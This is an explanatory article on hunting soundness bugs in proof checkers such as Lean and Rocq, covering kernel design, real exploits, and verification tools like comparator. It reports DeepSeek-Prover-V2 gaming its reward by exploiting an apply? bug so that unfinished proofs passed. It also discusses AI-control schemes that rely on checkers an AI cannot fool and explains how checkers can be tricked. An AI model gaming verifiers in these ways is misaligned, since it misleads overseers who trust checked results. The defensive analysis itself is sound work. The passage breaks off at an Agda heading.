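# Hunting for soundness bugs in proof checkers

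## What a proof checker guarantees and what a soundness bug is

A proof checker is a program that decides whether a formal proof is valid. A formal proof is written in an artificial language with fixed rules, so a program can check each step by comparing it with the rules, without using judgement. Most formal proofs are written in proof assistants, which are programs that help people write them. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Agda are among the best known. Mathematicians use them on arguments that are hard to referee, and engineers use them to prove that software or a chip meets its specification.

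If a working checker accepts a proof, the statement follows from the stated axioms by the rules of the logic. Acceptance doesn't guarantee that the axioms suit the problem or that the statement expresses what its author meant. A rejection doesn't show that the statement is false, since a true theorem can have a bad proof.

A soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of a statement that does not follow from the stated axioms. The opposite fault, a completeness bug, makes a checker reject a valid proof, which wastes people's time but cannot make them believe something false.

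### One small theorem, from text to verdict

Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line names the theorem and states that for any two propositions p and q, if "p and q" holds, then "q and p" holds. The other two lines are tactics, which are instructions for building a proof. They mean "assume p ∧ q and call that assumption h" and "pair the second half of h with the first half".

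Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of the system's manual, sets out what happens next. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. Then a large program, the elaborator, runs the tactics, fills in whatever the author left implicit and translates the result into a much simpler core language. What comes out is the proof term, a single expression that contains the whole proof:

```
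fun (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) => And.intro h.right h.left
```

In Lean's logic, a proposition is a type and a proof is a value of that type, so a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. For example, `And.intro` is a function that takes proofs of two propositions and returns a proof of their conjunction.

The proof term then goes to the kernel, the part of a proof assistant that makes the final decision to accept or reject a proof. According to ammkrn's *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the kernel first checks that the theorem's name is new, that the statement is a type, and that it contains no dangling variables. It then computes the type of the proof term itself. Here `h.right` proves q and `h.left` proves p, so the pair proves q ∧ p, and the whole function has the type "for all p and q, p ∧ q → q ∧ p". That matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the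 proof. If a bug in the elaborator had put the halves in the wrong order, the computed type would have ended in p ∧ q and the kernel would have rejected the proof.

The kernel treats two expressions as matching, even if they are written differently, when they agree after it unfolds definitions and carries out computations. It can therefore accept "both sides are identical" as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4. This means even a minimal kernel has to evaluate programs. It also has to check every new data type that a user defines, so there is more room for bugs than the swap example suggests.

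The kernel is still small compared with the code around it. Henrik Böving, replying in a forum thread started by Philogy (2024), *To what extent is Lean4 itself verified?*, put it at a couple of thousand lines of C++. Mario Carneiro, who has written a second kernel for Lean, added in the same thread that the elaborator has its own type checker, and that the kernel is a kind of backup in case this larger and more error-prone program is wrong. A faulty tactic can waste time, but the kernel will catch the bad proof term. However, the elaborator translates the *statement* as well as the proof, and the kernel can't detect a mistranslated statement because it checks only the one it receives.

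### Stored proofs and guarded theorems

Lean and Rocq keep the proof term as an object that users can save and give to someone else's checker. Proof assistants that allow this satisfy the de Bruijn criterion, named after N. G. de Bruijn. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) explains the appeal: someone who completely distrusts the proof can write their own checker. They then have to trust only the logic and their own program.

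The other main design came from a shortage of memory. Robin Milner's 1972 proof assistant at Stanford stored its proofs in full, on a machine that dozens of researchers shared and that could address little more than one megabyte. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep only the theorems and discard the proofs. Paulson relays a comparison to a lecturer who erases the early steps from a small blackboard to make room for later ones.

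This raises the worry that a program could output a theorem it never proved. To prevent this, Milner made "theorem" a protected data type in the programming language, usually written `thm`. Ordinary code can pass theorems around and inspect them, but only a short list of trusted functions, one for each inference rule of the logic, can create them, as Harrison (2001) describes in *The LCF Approach to Theorem Proving*. To prove the swap theorem this way, a user calls a function that returns the theorem "assuming p ∧ q, p ∧ q", two more that extract its halves, another that joins them in the new order, and a last one that turns the assumption into an "if". However much automation the user builds around these calls, "all values of type thm must be theorems", in the words of the 1979 Edinburgh LCF preface, which Paulson (2012) reproduces in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)*.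 HOL Light and Isabelle both descend from this system.

In Lean or Rocq, a bug hunter looks for a proof term that the kernel accepts but should reject. In an LCF-style system, the bug hunter looks for any way to create a value of type `thm` without following the logic's rules, whether through a badly coded rule or a hole in the programming language's type system. Stored proof terms make a suspected bug easier to investigate, because a second checker can examine the same term. An LCF-style kernel, as Paulson concedes, produces no certificate for anyone else to check.

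### What one proof of False is worth

People hunting for soundness bugs nearly always try to prove False, the proposition that is false by definition. Three lines of Lean show why proving False is enough.

```
theorem broken : False := (whatever the kernel wrongly accepts)
theorem rh     : RiemannHypothesis   := False.elim broken
theorem not_rh : ¬ RiemannHypothesis := False.elim broken
```

`False.elim` is a legitimate rule, and every ordinary logic has something like it. To prove a claim from "A or B", one has to prove it from A and also from B. False has no cases, since the logic provides no way to construct a proof of it, so an argument by cases from False leaves nothing to prove, whatever the claim. The rule is harmless as long as nobody has a proof of False. Once somebody does, the checker will accept every statement and its negation, so its verdicts carry no information.

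Any contradiction is enough to prove False. In Lean, "not P" means "P implies False", so a proof of P and a proof of not-P combine into a proof of False in one step.

### Four different faults

News of "a bug in Lean" can mean several things.

The logic itself may be inconsistent, meaning that its rules, applied correctly, prove False. Every faithful implementation will then accept the bad proof, so running a second checker for the same logic does not help. For Lean, consistency means that False has no axiom-free proof term. Arguing for this is a mathematical task, separate from getting the code right. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) formalises Lean's type theory and proves theorems about it, then separately proves that portions of a kernel follow that theory. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so any argument for Lean's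 consistency must assume something from outside the logic.

A user who adds a false axiom can also prove False, but that is not the checker's fault. Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem. A normal mathematical result relies on at most three: the axiom that equivalent propositions are equal, the axiom of choice, and a rule for treating related objects as equal. Any other axiom on the list is a reason for the reader to be careful.

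A soundness bug can also occur when the logic is sound but the kernel implements it incorrectly. On 28 July 2026, the Lean developers released a fix for a bug of this kind, found by Ramana Kumar (Lean, 2026). The kernel skipped a check when handling certain nested data types, so a malicious metaprogram (code that runs inside the proof assistant and builds proofs or declarations) could get it to accept a proof of False. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, as one would hope when the error is in one program rather than in the logic. However, Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda.

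Faults outside the kernel can have the same result. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a Lean file a few lines long that appeared to prove the theorem and showed blue check marks in the editor. The real formalisation took 13 million lines. The file used `native_decide`, a tactic that compiles a yes-or-no computation to machine code, runs it and accepts the answer without checking it. One of Lean's functions for extracting part of a string had a logical definition that disagreed with its compiled code. Given an astronomically large starting position, the logical definition returned the empty string, and the compiled code returned the entire original string. Together they "proved" that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and this contradiction was enough to derive Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel worked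 correctly throughout. The use of `native_decide` was visible in the proof's list of axioms, because the tactic adds its own entry there, so whether this counts as a soundness bug depends on whether the person checking had agreed to trust the compiler.

A proof checker's trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to be believable. It includes the kernel, the parser, the compiler that built the kernel, the operating system and the hardware. One way to shrink it is to check an exported proof, a plain data file of declarations and proof terms that a separate checker can read without running any of the proof author's code. The Lean tool comparator does this and also confirms that the theorem in the file is the one requested.

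The remaining fault is a correct proof of a badly stated theorem. For example, Lean accepts a proof that 1 / 0 = 0 because its library defines division by zero to give zero. This will mislead a reader who takes "/" to have its usual meaning. ammkrn describes how someone might mislead readers on purpose, by redefining a concept deep in the dependencies where no referee will look, or by using Unicode characters that resemble other ones. A search for proofs of False cannot find such cases, because the theorems follow from the definitions they use. Only the other three kinds of fault are soundness bugs.

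In practice, bad statements have probably done more damage than soundness bugs. When Schmalz (2012) asked on the Isabelle mailing list about soundness guarantees, Paulson answered that he had never seen work spoilt by a soundness bug in a theorem prover, but had seen much spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties.

### When the prover is not on your side

Paulson was describing people who wanted their theorems to be true. Such people find a kernel bug only by accident, and most of these bugs need an input so contrived that nobody would write it in good faith. The old track record is therefore much weaker evidence about proofs written without good faith. In their guide to validating proofs, the Lean developers distinguish honest proofs, whose authors may make mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to exploit bugs or mislead the user. They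 put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.

Several proposals for keeping powerful AI under control depend on a proof checker that the AI cannot trick into accepting an invalid proof. In the simplest version, the AI works in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and tries to prove a theorem that people have chosen. Its output goes only to the proof checker. The checker releases one bit, valid or not, and discards the proof, as *pivotal acts using an unaligned agi* describes, so the AI has no text with which to influence a reader. This method requires people to know in advance which theorem they want proved.

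Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose a much wider use of the same asymmetry. Finding a proof may take enormous intelligence, but checking one is mechanical and takes little computation, so humans could demand a safety proof for each action or program that an AI proposes and check it without having to trust the AI. They propose hardware that runs only code with such a proof. "Even the most powerful AGI can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem", they write. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, generalise the scheme to three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which provides a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The strongest certificate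 is a formal proof, but they also allow weaker ones, such as a bound on the probability of harm.

Tegmark and Omohundro's sentence is true of a consistent logic, but not necessarily of a program that implements one. No intelligence can derive False from rules that do not yield it, yet the Lean kernel of early July 2026 would have accepted a proof of False from anyone who knew how to exploit a bug in it. Tegmark and Omohundro expect a malicious AI to find whatever vulnerabilities exist wherever a proof of safety is missing, and this applies to the checker too, since it is also software.

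Mathematicians already rely on checkers for results that no person could read. In an early case, the Equational Theories Project, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) settled 22,028,942 questions about which algebraic laws imply which others. Lean checked the contributions because there were too many for human moderators to review. Those claims were mostly small, but on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a single proof, of the Riemann hypothesis, that runs to about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. He had found it with the AI model Claude. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he does not yet understand all of its arguments.

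A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics) certified the proof, using checks that correspond closely to the ways a verdict can go wrong. They confirmed that the theorem's statement, which is short enough for people to read, was identical to the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published that definition in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* before this proof existed. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems rest on the three standard axioms alone. This rules out the `native_decide` trick. The checkers worked from an inert export, out of reach of any hostile code in the source files. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*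 (2026), there were several checkers, written in different programming languages, and two came with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

Under the Lean developers' definition, 17 million unread lines written by an AI count as malicious input, and the people who certified them took the corresponding precautions. There is no sign that Claude was trying to get a false proof accepted.

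## Choosing the target and defining what counts as a break

Limperg (2023), in *PSA about trusting Lean proofs*, posted a short Lean file that ends with an accepted proof of False. Lean keeps accepted theorems in a table called the environment and does not check them again when a later proof cites them. A metaprogram in the file wrote a "theorem" named `falso`, whose statement was False, directly into this table without sending it to the kernel. Any later proof could then cite `falso`, and the command that lists a theorem's axioms reported none.

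Mario Carneiro replied that he had known of the trick for some time and did not consider it a soundness bug. The kernel never received the proof, so it had made no mistake. But anyone who paid for theorems and accepted every file that compiled would have lost money to it. "Lean" is therefore too vague a target. A bug hunter has to state the checker, its version and its setup, and most of the arguments are about the setup. A break is a reproducible input that makes that checker, in that version and setup, accept a proof of False.

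The input format determines how much an attacker can target. An attacker who submits source code can target the parser, the elaborator and every tactic. Lean's `.olean` files, which store compiled results, bypass all of these, but Lean loads them directly into memory and follows the pointers inside them, so a crafted file can corrupt the checker's data. An exported proof is plain text in which the attacker can choose little besides the declarations.

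The hunt is pointless if the attacker's code may run in the checker's process. Joachim Breitner noted in Limperg's thread that such code could in theory replace the kernel with a tampered one. For this reason, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) plays down a kernel bug that allows a proof of False. Only a metaprogram in the kernel's process can exploit the bug, and such a program already has more direct ways to cheat.

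The statement to prove has to come from someone other than the attacker. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives an example that comes down to two lines:

```
local instance : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem odd_sum : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first line makes "+" mean multiplication on natural numbers. The theorem is then true, since 1 × 0 = 0, so nobody has proved anything false. Lean compiles it, reports no suspicious axioms and prints it back as 1 + 0 = 0. A user who had specified the statement beforehand would discover that the submitted theorem is different. Otherwise, they would have to find the first line, possibly among a million others.

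The allowed axioms and the version also have to be settled in advance, and both have changed the verdict on real findings.

### Compiling the source

The everyday check is to compile the file. According to Lean's documentation, a build without errors or warnings means that the kernel has accepted a proof of the statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms that the file and its imports declare. This catches accidental bugs in tactics and unfinished proofs in the file itself, but not gaps in the files it imports. If an imported lemma contains `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, a theorem that depends on it still compiles without a warning.

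The command `#print axioms` finds gaps left by `sorry`, because Lean turns each one into an axiom. But the command has had bugs too. Release notes in the Lean Language Reference describe one in which it missed axioms that other axioms referred to, so its list for a proof that relied on the compiler could omit the axiom that shows this reliance.

In spring 2025, the AI model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 got invalid proofs past the compile step. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for proofs that passed. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) explains the trick it had learned. The tactic `apply?` searches the library for a lemma that fits the goal and closes the goal with a `sorry`. If the proof also jumped between universe levels, the sizes into which Lean sorts its types, Lean 4.9.0 gave no warning about the `sorry`, did not add the theorem to the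 environment and never sent it to the kernel. DeepSeek had apparently checked only that Lean reported no problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) counts at least three affected proofs among the model's claimed benchmark solutions.

This happened because `apply?` left a "synthetic" `sorry` without reporting an error. A tactic may leave that kind only if it also reports an error. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.20.0* (2025) records the fix, which makes `apply?` use the ordinary kind instead. The kernel did not accept anything false in either version, but the same file can look like a proved theorem in one and an unfinished one in the other, so a report of a break is worth little without a version number.

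`#print axioms` would have exposed the three proofs, but only by luck, because it would have reported that the theorem did not exist. The programmer known as GasStationManager commented that any model trained this way will use an exploit once it happens to find one, because the result gets the same reward as a correct proof.

### Replaying stored proofs

Scott Morrison had a prototype checker running within a day of Limperg's post. The tool that followed, lean4checker, reads the `.olean` files and rechecks each stored declaration with the kernel, without running any metaprograms. Limperg's `falso` fails this check at once because its supposed proof does not have the type False. Replaying also catches unintentional bugs in how Lean manages the kernel's state, for instance when it processes several proofs in parallel. The tool has come with Lean since version 4.28.0 under the name leanchecker,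 according to the *Deprecated* notice on its old page.

It uses Lean's own kernel, so it is not an independent checker, and a bug in the kernel will let the same bad proof through twice. It also has no record of which theorem the user wanted, so it accepts Rute's redefined plus sign. It also accepts a file with the theorem missing, as in the DeepSeek case, because the remaining declarations are all valid.

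Days after that case, Rute set out what a checker for hostile submissions would need. It should check exported proof terms in a trusted kernel and compare the submitted theorem with an independently written reference statement. It should also work out each theorem's axioms itself, because `#print axioms` is user-interface code and may have bugs. No tactic, macro or other user code should be able to fool the checker. He would accept a few wrongly rejected proofs, but no wrongly accepted ones. He also asked the Lean developers to support the tool officially and to publish a specification so that others could build their own versions.

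For a bug hunter, his most important demand was that any wrong acceptance should count as a kernel bug, even if the fault lies elsewhere. That widens the target from a few thousand lines of kernel code to everything that can affect whether a proof is accepted. Chris Bailey, who wrote the independent checker nanoda, doubted that one tool could serve everyone, because replaying a whole library takes too long inside a training loop.

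GasStationManager had already built SafeVerify, a partial solution. It takes two `.olean` files, one with the wanted statement and one with the submitted proof. It replays the submission through the kernel, checks that the statements match and allows only the three standard axioms. This stops attacks that redefine the plus sign or leave out the theorem, but SafeVerify still loads `.olean` files that the attacker produced.

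### The malformed number of January 2026

Hanson (2026), in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, got Fermat's Last Theorem past both SafeVerify and lean4checker. To save time, Lean's kernel does arithmetic on natural numbers with ordinary machine routines. Hanson used an unsafe cast, which relabels data without converting it, to present the integer −4,294,967,296 as a natural number. A metaprogram then put this object into a definition and passed the definition to the kernel.

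The comparison routines were not written to handle the malformed number, and they returned that it was neither less than or equal to 2⁶³ − 1 nor greater than it. Any statement follows from this contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The list of axioms showed only one of the three standard ones. The `.olean` file preserved the malformed number exactly, so replaying the file gave the same wrong answers.

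SafeVerify was supposed to ban unsafe definitions, but it checked for them after the replay, which had already dropped them. GasStationManager fixed this in under six hours by moving the check before the replay.

People in the thread disagreed about whether Hanson had found a soundness bug. Hanson wasn't sure, and called the proof valid "in the same sense that missingno is a real pokemon" (MissingNo. is a glitch creature in the early Pokémon games). GasStationManager thought the kernel should either handle numbers robustly or leave them to the compiler. Henrik Böving, a Lean developer, considered the number a distraction. He argued that anyone who can place arbitrary data in the kernel's memory will find another way to exploit it, such as pointers to the wrong places, and that the kernel cannot guard against every such attack. He suspected that similar attacks would work on Rocq's kernel.

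Böving's view gives bug hunters a usable way to decide what counts as a break. By that standard, Hanson broke SafeVerify, a tool for judging untrusted submissions, and lean4checker when it is used for the same purpose, but he did not break a kernel that receives only well-formed data.

### Exporting the proof first

Böving had designed the tool comparator around this problem, and it rejected Hanson's file. The export step wrote the malformed number as the digits 4294967296, which are read back in as an ordinary natural number, so the contradiction disappears.

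To use comparator, someone writes a trusted "challenge" file that states the theorem, and lists the axioms a proof may use. Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, describes what happens to the submitted solution:

1. Comparator compiles the challenge and the solution in a sandbox, which limits what hostile code can do to the machine.
2. A separate program, lean4export, turns both results into text, also in a sandbox.
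3. Comparator reads the text and checks that every definition behind the theorem's statement is the same in both files.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. It sends the solution's declarations to Lean's kernel and, if the user has switched this on, to nanoda as well.

In *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025), a thread about the design, Böving explains that the export runs as a separate process so that an attacker who took over the exporter could only send text to comparator, and could not make it print "accept". The checking logic was 176 lines long. A check that included all of Mathlib took 20 seconds on one processor core, which is fast enough for a final verdict but, Böving guesses, at least twenty times too slow for training an AI.

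Comparator appears to address the `apply?` bug, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it does not. The faulty version of Lean never stored the theorem, so comparator would have nothing to match against the challenge. Böving also lists this kind of trick among those that comparator's design blocks.

A more plausible gap was in the prelude, the basic definitions that every Lean file normally starts from. Joseph Myers asked about a solution that tampers with the prelude, and Böving conceded that such a solution could alter a part that the challenge did not use. Comparator now always compares the basic definitions that the kernel treats specially.

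The check can still go wrong in several ways. The kernel may have a bug that a text file can trigger. The sandbox may leak, and the documentation includes a workaround for a known hole in the current one. The challenge may also be badly written. Suppose it asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, with "true" or "false" as the intended answer. A solver can supply the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one line. According to the documentation, a further reviewer, possibly human, must look at any solution in which the solver fills in a definition.

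Comparator also requires that nobody has compiled the solution on the same machine beforehand, because hostile code could have rewritten the challenge. In *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025), Boris Alexeev pointed out that he compiles his AI-assisted proofs many times while working on them. Rute suggested keeping the challenge somewhere safe and doing the final check on a fresh machine. He also thought that such an attack was beyond the AI of December 2025. Seven months later, Patrick Hulin found the kernel bug behind Lean 4.32.1 with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would be unwise to rely on that assumption now.

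None of the people with AI-written proofs who answered Rute had used comparator. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, plans to include the tool in the standard distribution and to add a build mode that skips the kernel. Users would then have to run a separate command to check their proofs, so they could no longer mistake a successful build for a checked proof.

### Trusting compiled code

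The tactic `native_decide` trusts compiled code, which greatly enlarges the trusted base. A Lean function can have a compiled replacement written separately from its logical definition, and nothing checks that the two agree. In the January thread, Hanson defined a constant as "true", attached "false" as its compiled replacement, and proved False a few lines later. In Rute's thread on a better checker, Niels Voss counted hundreds of such replacements in Lean and thought it very unlikely that all were correct.

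He was right. The string-slicing fault behind Trail of Bits' "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem was a disagreement of this kind in Lean's own library, so the attacker did not have to plant one. The firm came across it while trying out a code-review method with GPT-5.6. The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The Lean team merged a fix for the memory-safety part about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days.

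The visibility of this trust has also changed. Lean used to record it under general-purpose axioms, and the kernel called the compiler while checking the proof, which outside checkers could not do. *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) announced that the tactic would instead run the computation once and record the result as a new axiom, with a name that can be traced to the line responsible. Trail of Bits' proof contained such an axiom, so Comparator would reject it if set to allow only the three standard axioms.

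### Grading a finding

Release notes in the Lean Language Reference distinguish kernel bugs that need a malicious metaprogram in the same process from those that survive export. Bugs that survive export also affect comparator, unless the user adds an outside checker. Ramana Kumar's bug, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), survives export. The same distinction applies to faults outside the kernel, but it excludes plain crashes. For example, the memory overflow that fuzzing exposed in Lean's runtime is a fault in the trusted base, but it becomes a break only if somebody turns it into an accepted proof. The table lists findings roughly from least to most serious for someone who checks exported proofs.

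| Finding | Needs the attacker's code in the checker's process? | Survives export? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `apply?` bug | No | No, there is no theorem to export | Suspicious acceptance |
| Rute's redefined plus sign | No | Yes, but it fails the statement comparison | Suspicious acceptance |
| Limperg's inserted theorem | Yes | No | False, bypassing the kernel |
| Hulin's kernel bug | Yes | No | False |
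| Hanson's malformed number | No, an `.olean` file can carry it | No | False |
| Trail of Bits' string fault | No, only `native_decide` | Only with an extra axiom | False, if the user allows that axiom |
| Kumar's kernel bug | No | Yes | False |

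## Where inconsistencies come from in dependent type theories

Lean, Rocq and Agda implement dependent type theories, logics in which types can mention values. For example, "list of length n" is a type for every number n. Since propositions are types and False is a type with no constructors, someone looking for a soundness bug has to make the kernel accept a value of an empty type. Logicians discovered the main ways to do this decades ago, as paradoxes, and modern kernels have rules that block them. Bugs tend to be in the code for these rules, or to arise from interactions between two rules that nobody had considered together.

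### Universes and Girard's paradox

Types are also values, so every type needs a type. The type theory Per Martin-Löf proposed in 1971 had a single type of all types, which contained itself. Jean-Yves Girard showed that this made the theory inconsistent. Modern systems use a hierarchy of universes instead. In Lean, `Type` belongs to `Type 1`, which belongs to `Type 2`, and so on. Propositions have their own universe, `Prop`, at the bottom.

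A type of trees shows what the ladder prevents:

```
inductive Tree : Type 1 where
  | node : (A : Type) → (A → Tree) → Tree
```

A tree node has one branch for each value of some type A, and a tree can be treated as a set whose members are its branches. Russell's paradox uses the tree whose branches are all the trees that are not branches of themselves. Building it requires A to be a type of trees, but such a type is in `Type 1` and A must come from `Type`, so Lean rejects the tree. If `Type` contained itself, Lean would accept the tree, which would be a branch of itself exactly when it was not. Girard's paradox derives a contradiction using only function types. Hurkens published a short version in 1995, which is convenient for finishing an exploit because it gives a proof of False once a universe contains itself.

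Rocq users seldom write universe levels. Rocq gives each `Type` an unknown level and collects constraints such as u < v while it checks the file. The file passes if some assignment of numbers to the levels satisfies every constraint. Losing or weakening one constraint can be enough to allow Girard's paradox. Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, the developers' official list of such faults, includes an arithmetic error in the code, not a flaw in the theory, that made version 8.10 simplify the level Set+2 to Set+1. The universe at level Set+1 belongs to the one at Set+2, so after the simplification it belonged to itself. Gaëtan Gilbert, one of the developers, used this to prove False with an adapted form of Hurkens' paradox.

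In Lean, if P x is a proposition, then "for every x in A, P x" is also a proposition, at level 0, however large A is. If P x is a data type instead, the level is the larger of the levels of A and P x. Lean writes both cases as imax a b, where a is the level of A and b is the level of P x. This is 0 if b is 0 and otherwise the maximum of a and b. Two levels can therefore look different but be equal, as imax 1 0 and 0 are.

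### Inductive types and positivity

Users define most types by listing constructors, as with `node` above. Rocq's manual says that a value of such an inductive type can nest only finitely many constructors, which is why proofs by induction work. Some lists of constructors would destroy this property:

```
inductive Bad where
  | mk : (Bad → False) → Bad

def out (b : Bad) : False :=
  match b with
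  | .mk f => f b
```

A value of `Bad` contains a refutation of `Bad`. The function `out` extracts that refutation and applies it to the value it came from. So `out` is also a refutation of `Bad`, `mk out` is a value of `Bad`, and `out (mk out)` is a proof of False. These two definitions express the liar paradox without recursion.

Lean and Rocq block it with the positivity condition: in the type of a constructor's argument, the type being defined may not appear to the left of an arrow. The condition allows `Tree`, whose constructor takes a function that returns trees, but rejects `Bad`, because `mk` takes a function whose input is a `Bad`. The check is harder when a constructor takes, say, a list of the type being defined, because the kernel must also check how the list type uses its parameter. Ramana Kumar's bug, which he first used for a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, was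 in the code for these nested types.

### Termination and the guard checker

A function that calls itself forever never has to deliver what its type promises. Tan and Forster (2025), in *Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq*, give a one-line example:

```
Fixpoint boom (x : nat) {struct x} : False := boom x.
```

If Rocq accepted the definition of `boom`, `boom 0` would be a proof of False. A looping function that returns a number could also lead to a contradiction. For example, `inf` would satisfy `inf 1 = inf 1 + 1`, but no number is its own successor.

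Rocq's kernel therefore contains a guard checker, which accepts a recursive function only if each recursive call is on a smaller piece of the original argument. Addition, for example, can strip a constructor from the first number and recurse on what remains. Whether something counts as a smaller piece is often less obvious. Tan and Forster give the example of division by repeated subtraction, where the recursive call is on n − d and the checker has to inspect the definition of subtraction to establish that this is small enough.

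Case analysis causes trouble of its own. The result of a case analysis counts as smaller if the result in every branch does. A case analysis on a proof of False has no branches, so it counts as smaller than anything, which is reasonable, since code that starts from a proof of False can never run. Coq's *guard.v*, an old test file, tries to exploit this:

```
Fixpoint F (n:nat) : False := F (match F n with end).
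```

The outer call looks fine because its argument is an empty case analysis. The checker has to detect the inner call, `F n`, which applies `F` to the original number.

The guard checker is about 1,000 lines of OCaml. Christine Paulin-Mohring wrote the first version in 1994, and several people have since extended, relaxed and restricted it. As a result, Tan and Forster write, it has no exact specification. This makes it harder to distinguish an inconsistent theory from a missing check in the code. The code for universes can be compared with a written rule, but Rocq's termination rule is defined only by the code, so one can only say that the checker accepted something it shouldn't have.

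### Proof irrelevance and definitional equality

In Lean's logic, any two proofs of the same proposition are equal. This principle, called proof irrelevance, requires that nobody can store information in a proof and read it back. Coq's *proofirrelevance.v* records a case in which that was possible. Because of a bug in its treatment of universes, a beta of version 8.1 accepted a type with the constructor `hide : bool → bool_in_prop` as a proposition. Then `hide true` and `hide false` were two proofs of one proposition, and the file proves them different, which refutes proof irrelevance. This alone doesn't prove False in Coq, where proof irrelevance is optional. But the principle follows from excluded middle ("P or not P"), as Rocq's *Library Coq.Logic.ClassicalFacts* shows, so anyone who assumed excluded middle could have proved False.

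Lean and Rocq prevent this by restricting what a program can extract from a proof. A proof can be used only to build other proofs, with a few exceptions for proofs that carry no information. The restriction works only if the kernel correctly decides which types are propositions.

The kernel treats 2 + 2 and 4 as the same by checking definitional equality. This check is an attractive target because a wrong answer leaves little trace. The proof term for "both sides are identical" looks the same whether or not the kernel was right to accept it.

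The theory is also not fully settled. Carneiro once gave a proof that every Lean expression has only one type, up to definitional equality, but he later found a mistake in it and, in 2024, listed the claim as a conjecture. His argument for Lean's consistency can be made without the claim, but he needs some form of it to prove that a type checker is correct.

### The guard checker and propositional extensionality

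Propositional extensionality, the axiom that equivalent propositions are equal, is true if one thinks of a proposition as simply a truth value, and Coq's library of sets assumed it. In December 2013 Coq users discovered that it conflicts with the guard checker. The following is adapted from the version that Roux (2014), in *newbie questions about homotopy theory & advantage of UF/Coq*, posted to the Agda mailing list:

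```
Hypothesis e : (False -> False) = True.

Fixpoint loop (u : True) : False :=
  loop (match e in (_ = T) return T with
        | eq_refl => fun x : False => match x with end
        end).
```

"False implies False" and True are both true, so each implies the other and the axiom makes them equal, which justifies the hypothesis `e`. The function `loop` takes a proof of True and calls itself on a new argument. That argument is a function from False to False, which the outer `match` relabels as a proof of True using `e`.

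The guard checker had to check whether this argument was a smaller piece of `u`. It ignored the relabelling and checked only the function's body, which is an empty case analysis and so counts as smaller than anything, and it accepted the definition. But only the body is unreachable. The function itself is a valid value, and the relabelling makes it a proof of True, so `loop` calls itself forever. Applying `loop` to the standard proof of True gives a proof of False.

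Maxime Dénès, a Coq developer, traced the fault to the way the checker defined "smaller piece" for case analyses that change a type. He quickly had a patch, but he wrote that the hard part was to avoid ruling out legitimate recursive functions on data whose types depend on values. The restriction was added about ten months later, on 28 October 2014, under the title "Tentative fix for the commutative cut subterm rule".

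Without the axiom, the same argument proves only that propositional extensionality is false, which is unwelcome but not a contradiction in Coq itself. Coq's list places the case under conflicts with axioms and describes it as an incompatibility rather than a bug. It also records that the library of sets had been inconsistent from the start, since version 6.1. Roux found it disturbing that Coq could lack the usual interpretation in which a proposition is either true or false. That seems the better reaction, because a kernel that refutes an axiom most mathematicians take for granted is of little use to them, even if it is consistent on its own.

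The same kind of mistake has recurred. Coq's *bug_21053.v*, a test shipped with Rocq 9.1, involves an equality between the type of natural numbers and itself. Under the univalence axiom, which makes types equal when their values correspond one to one, such an equality can swap 0 and 1. The recursive function in the test strips a constructor from 1, relabels the resulting 0 along the equality and gets 1 back. Its value at 1 must then be one more than itself. VulnCheck's security advisory *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* describes another variant, in which relabelling along an equality of types alters the record of which parts of a type are recursive. The guard checker relies on this record without checking it again.

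### Agda options that fail together

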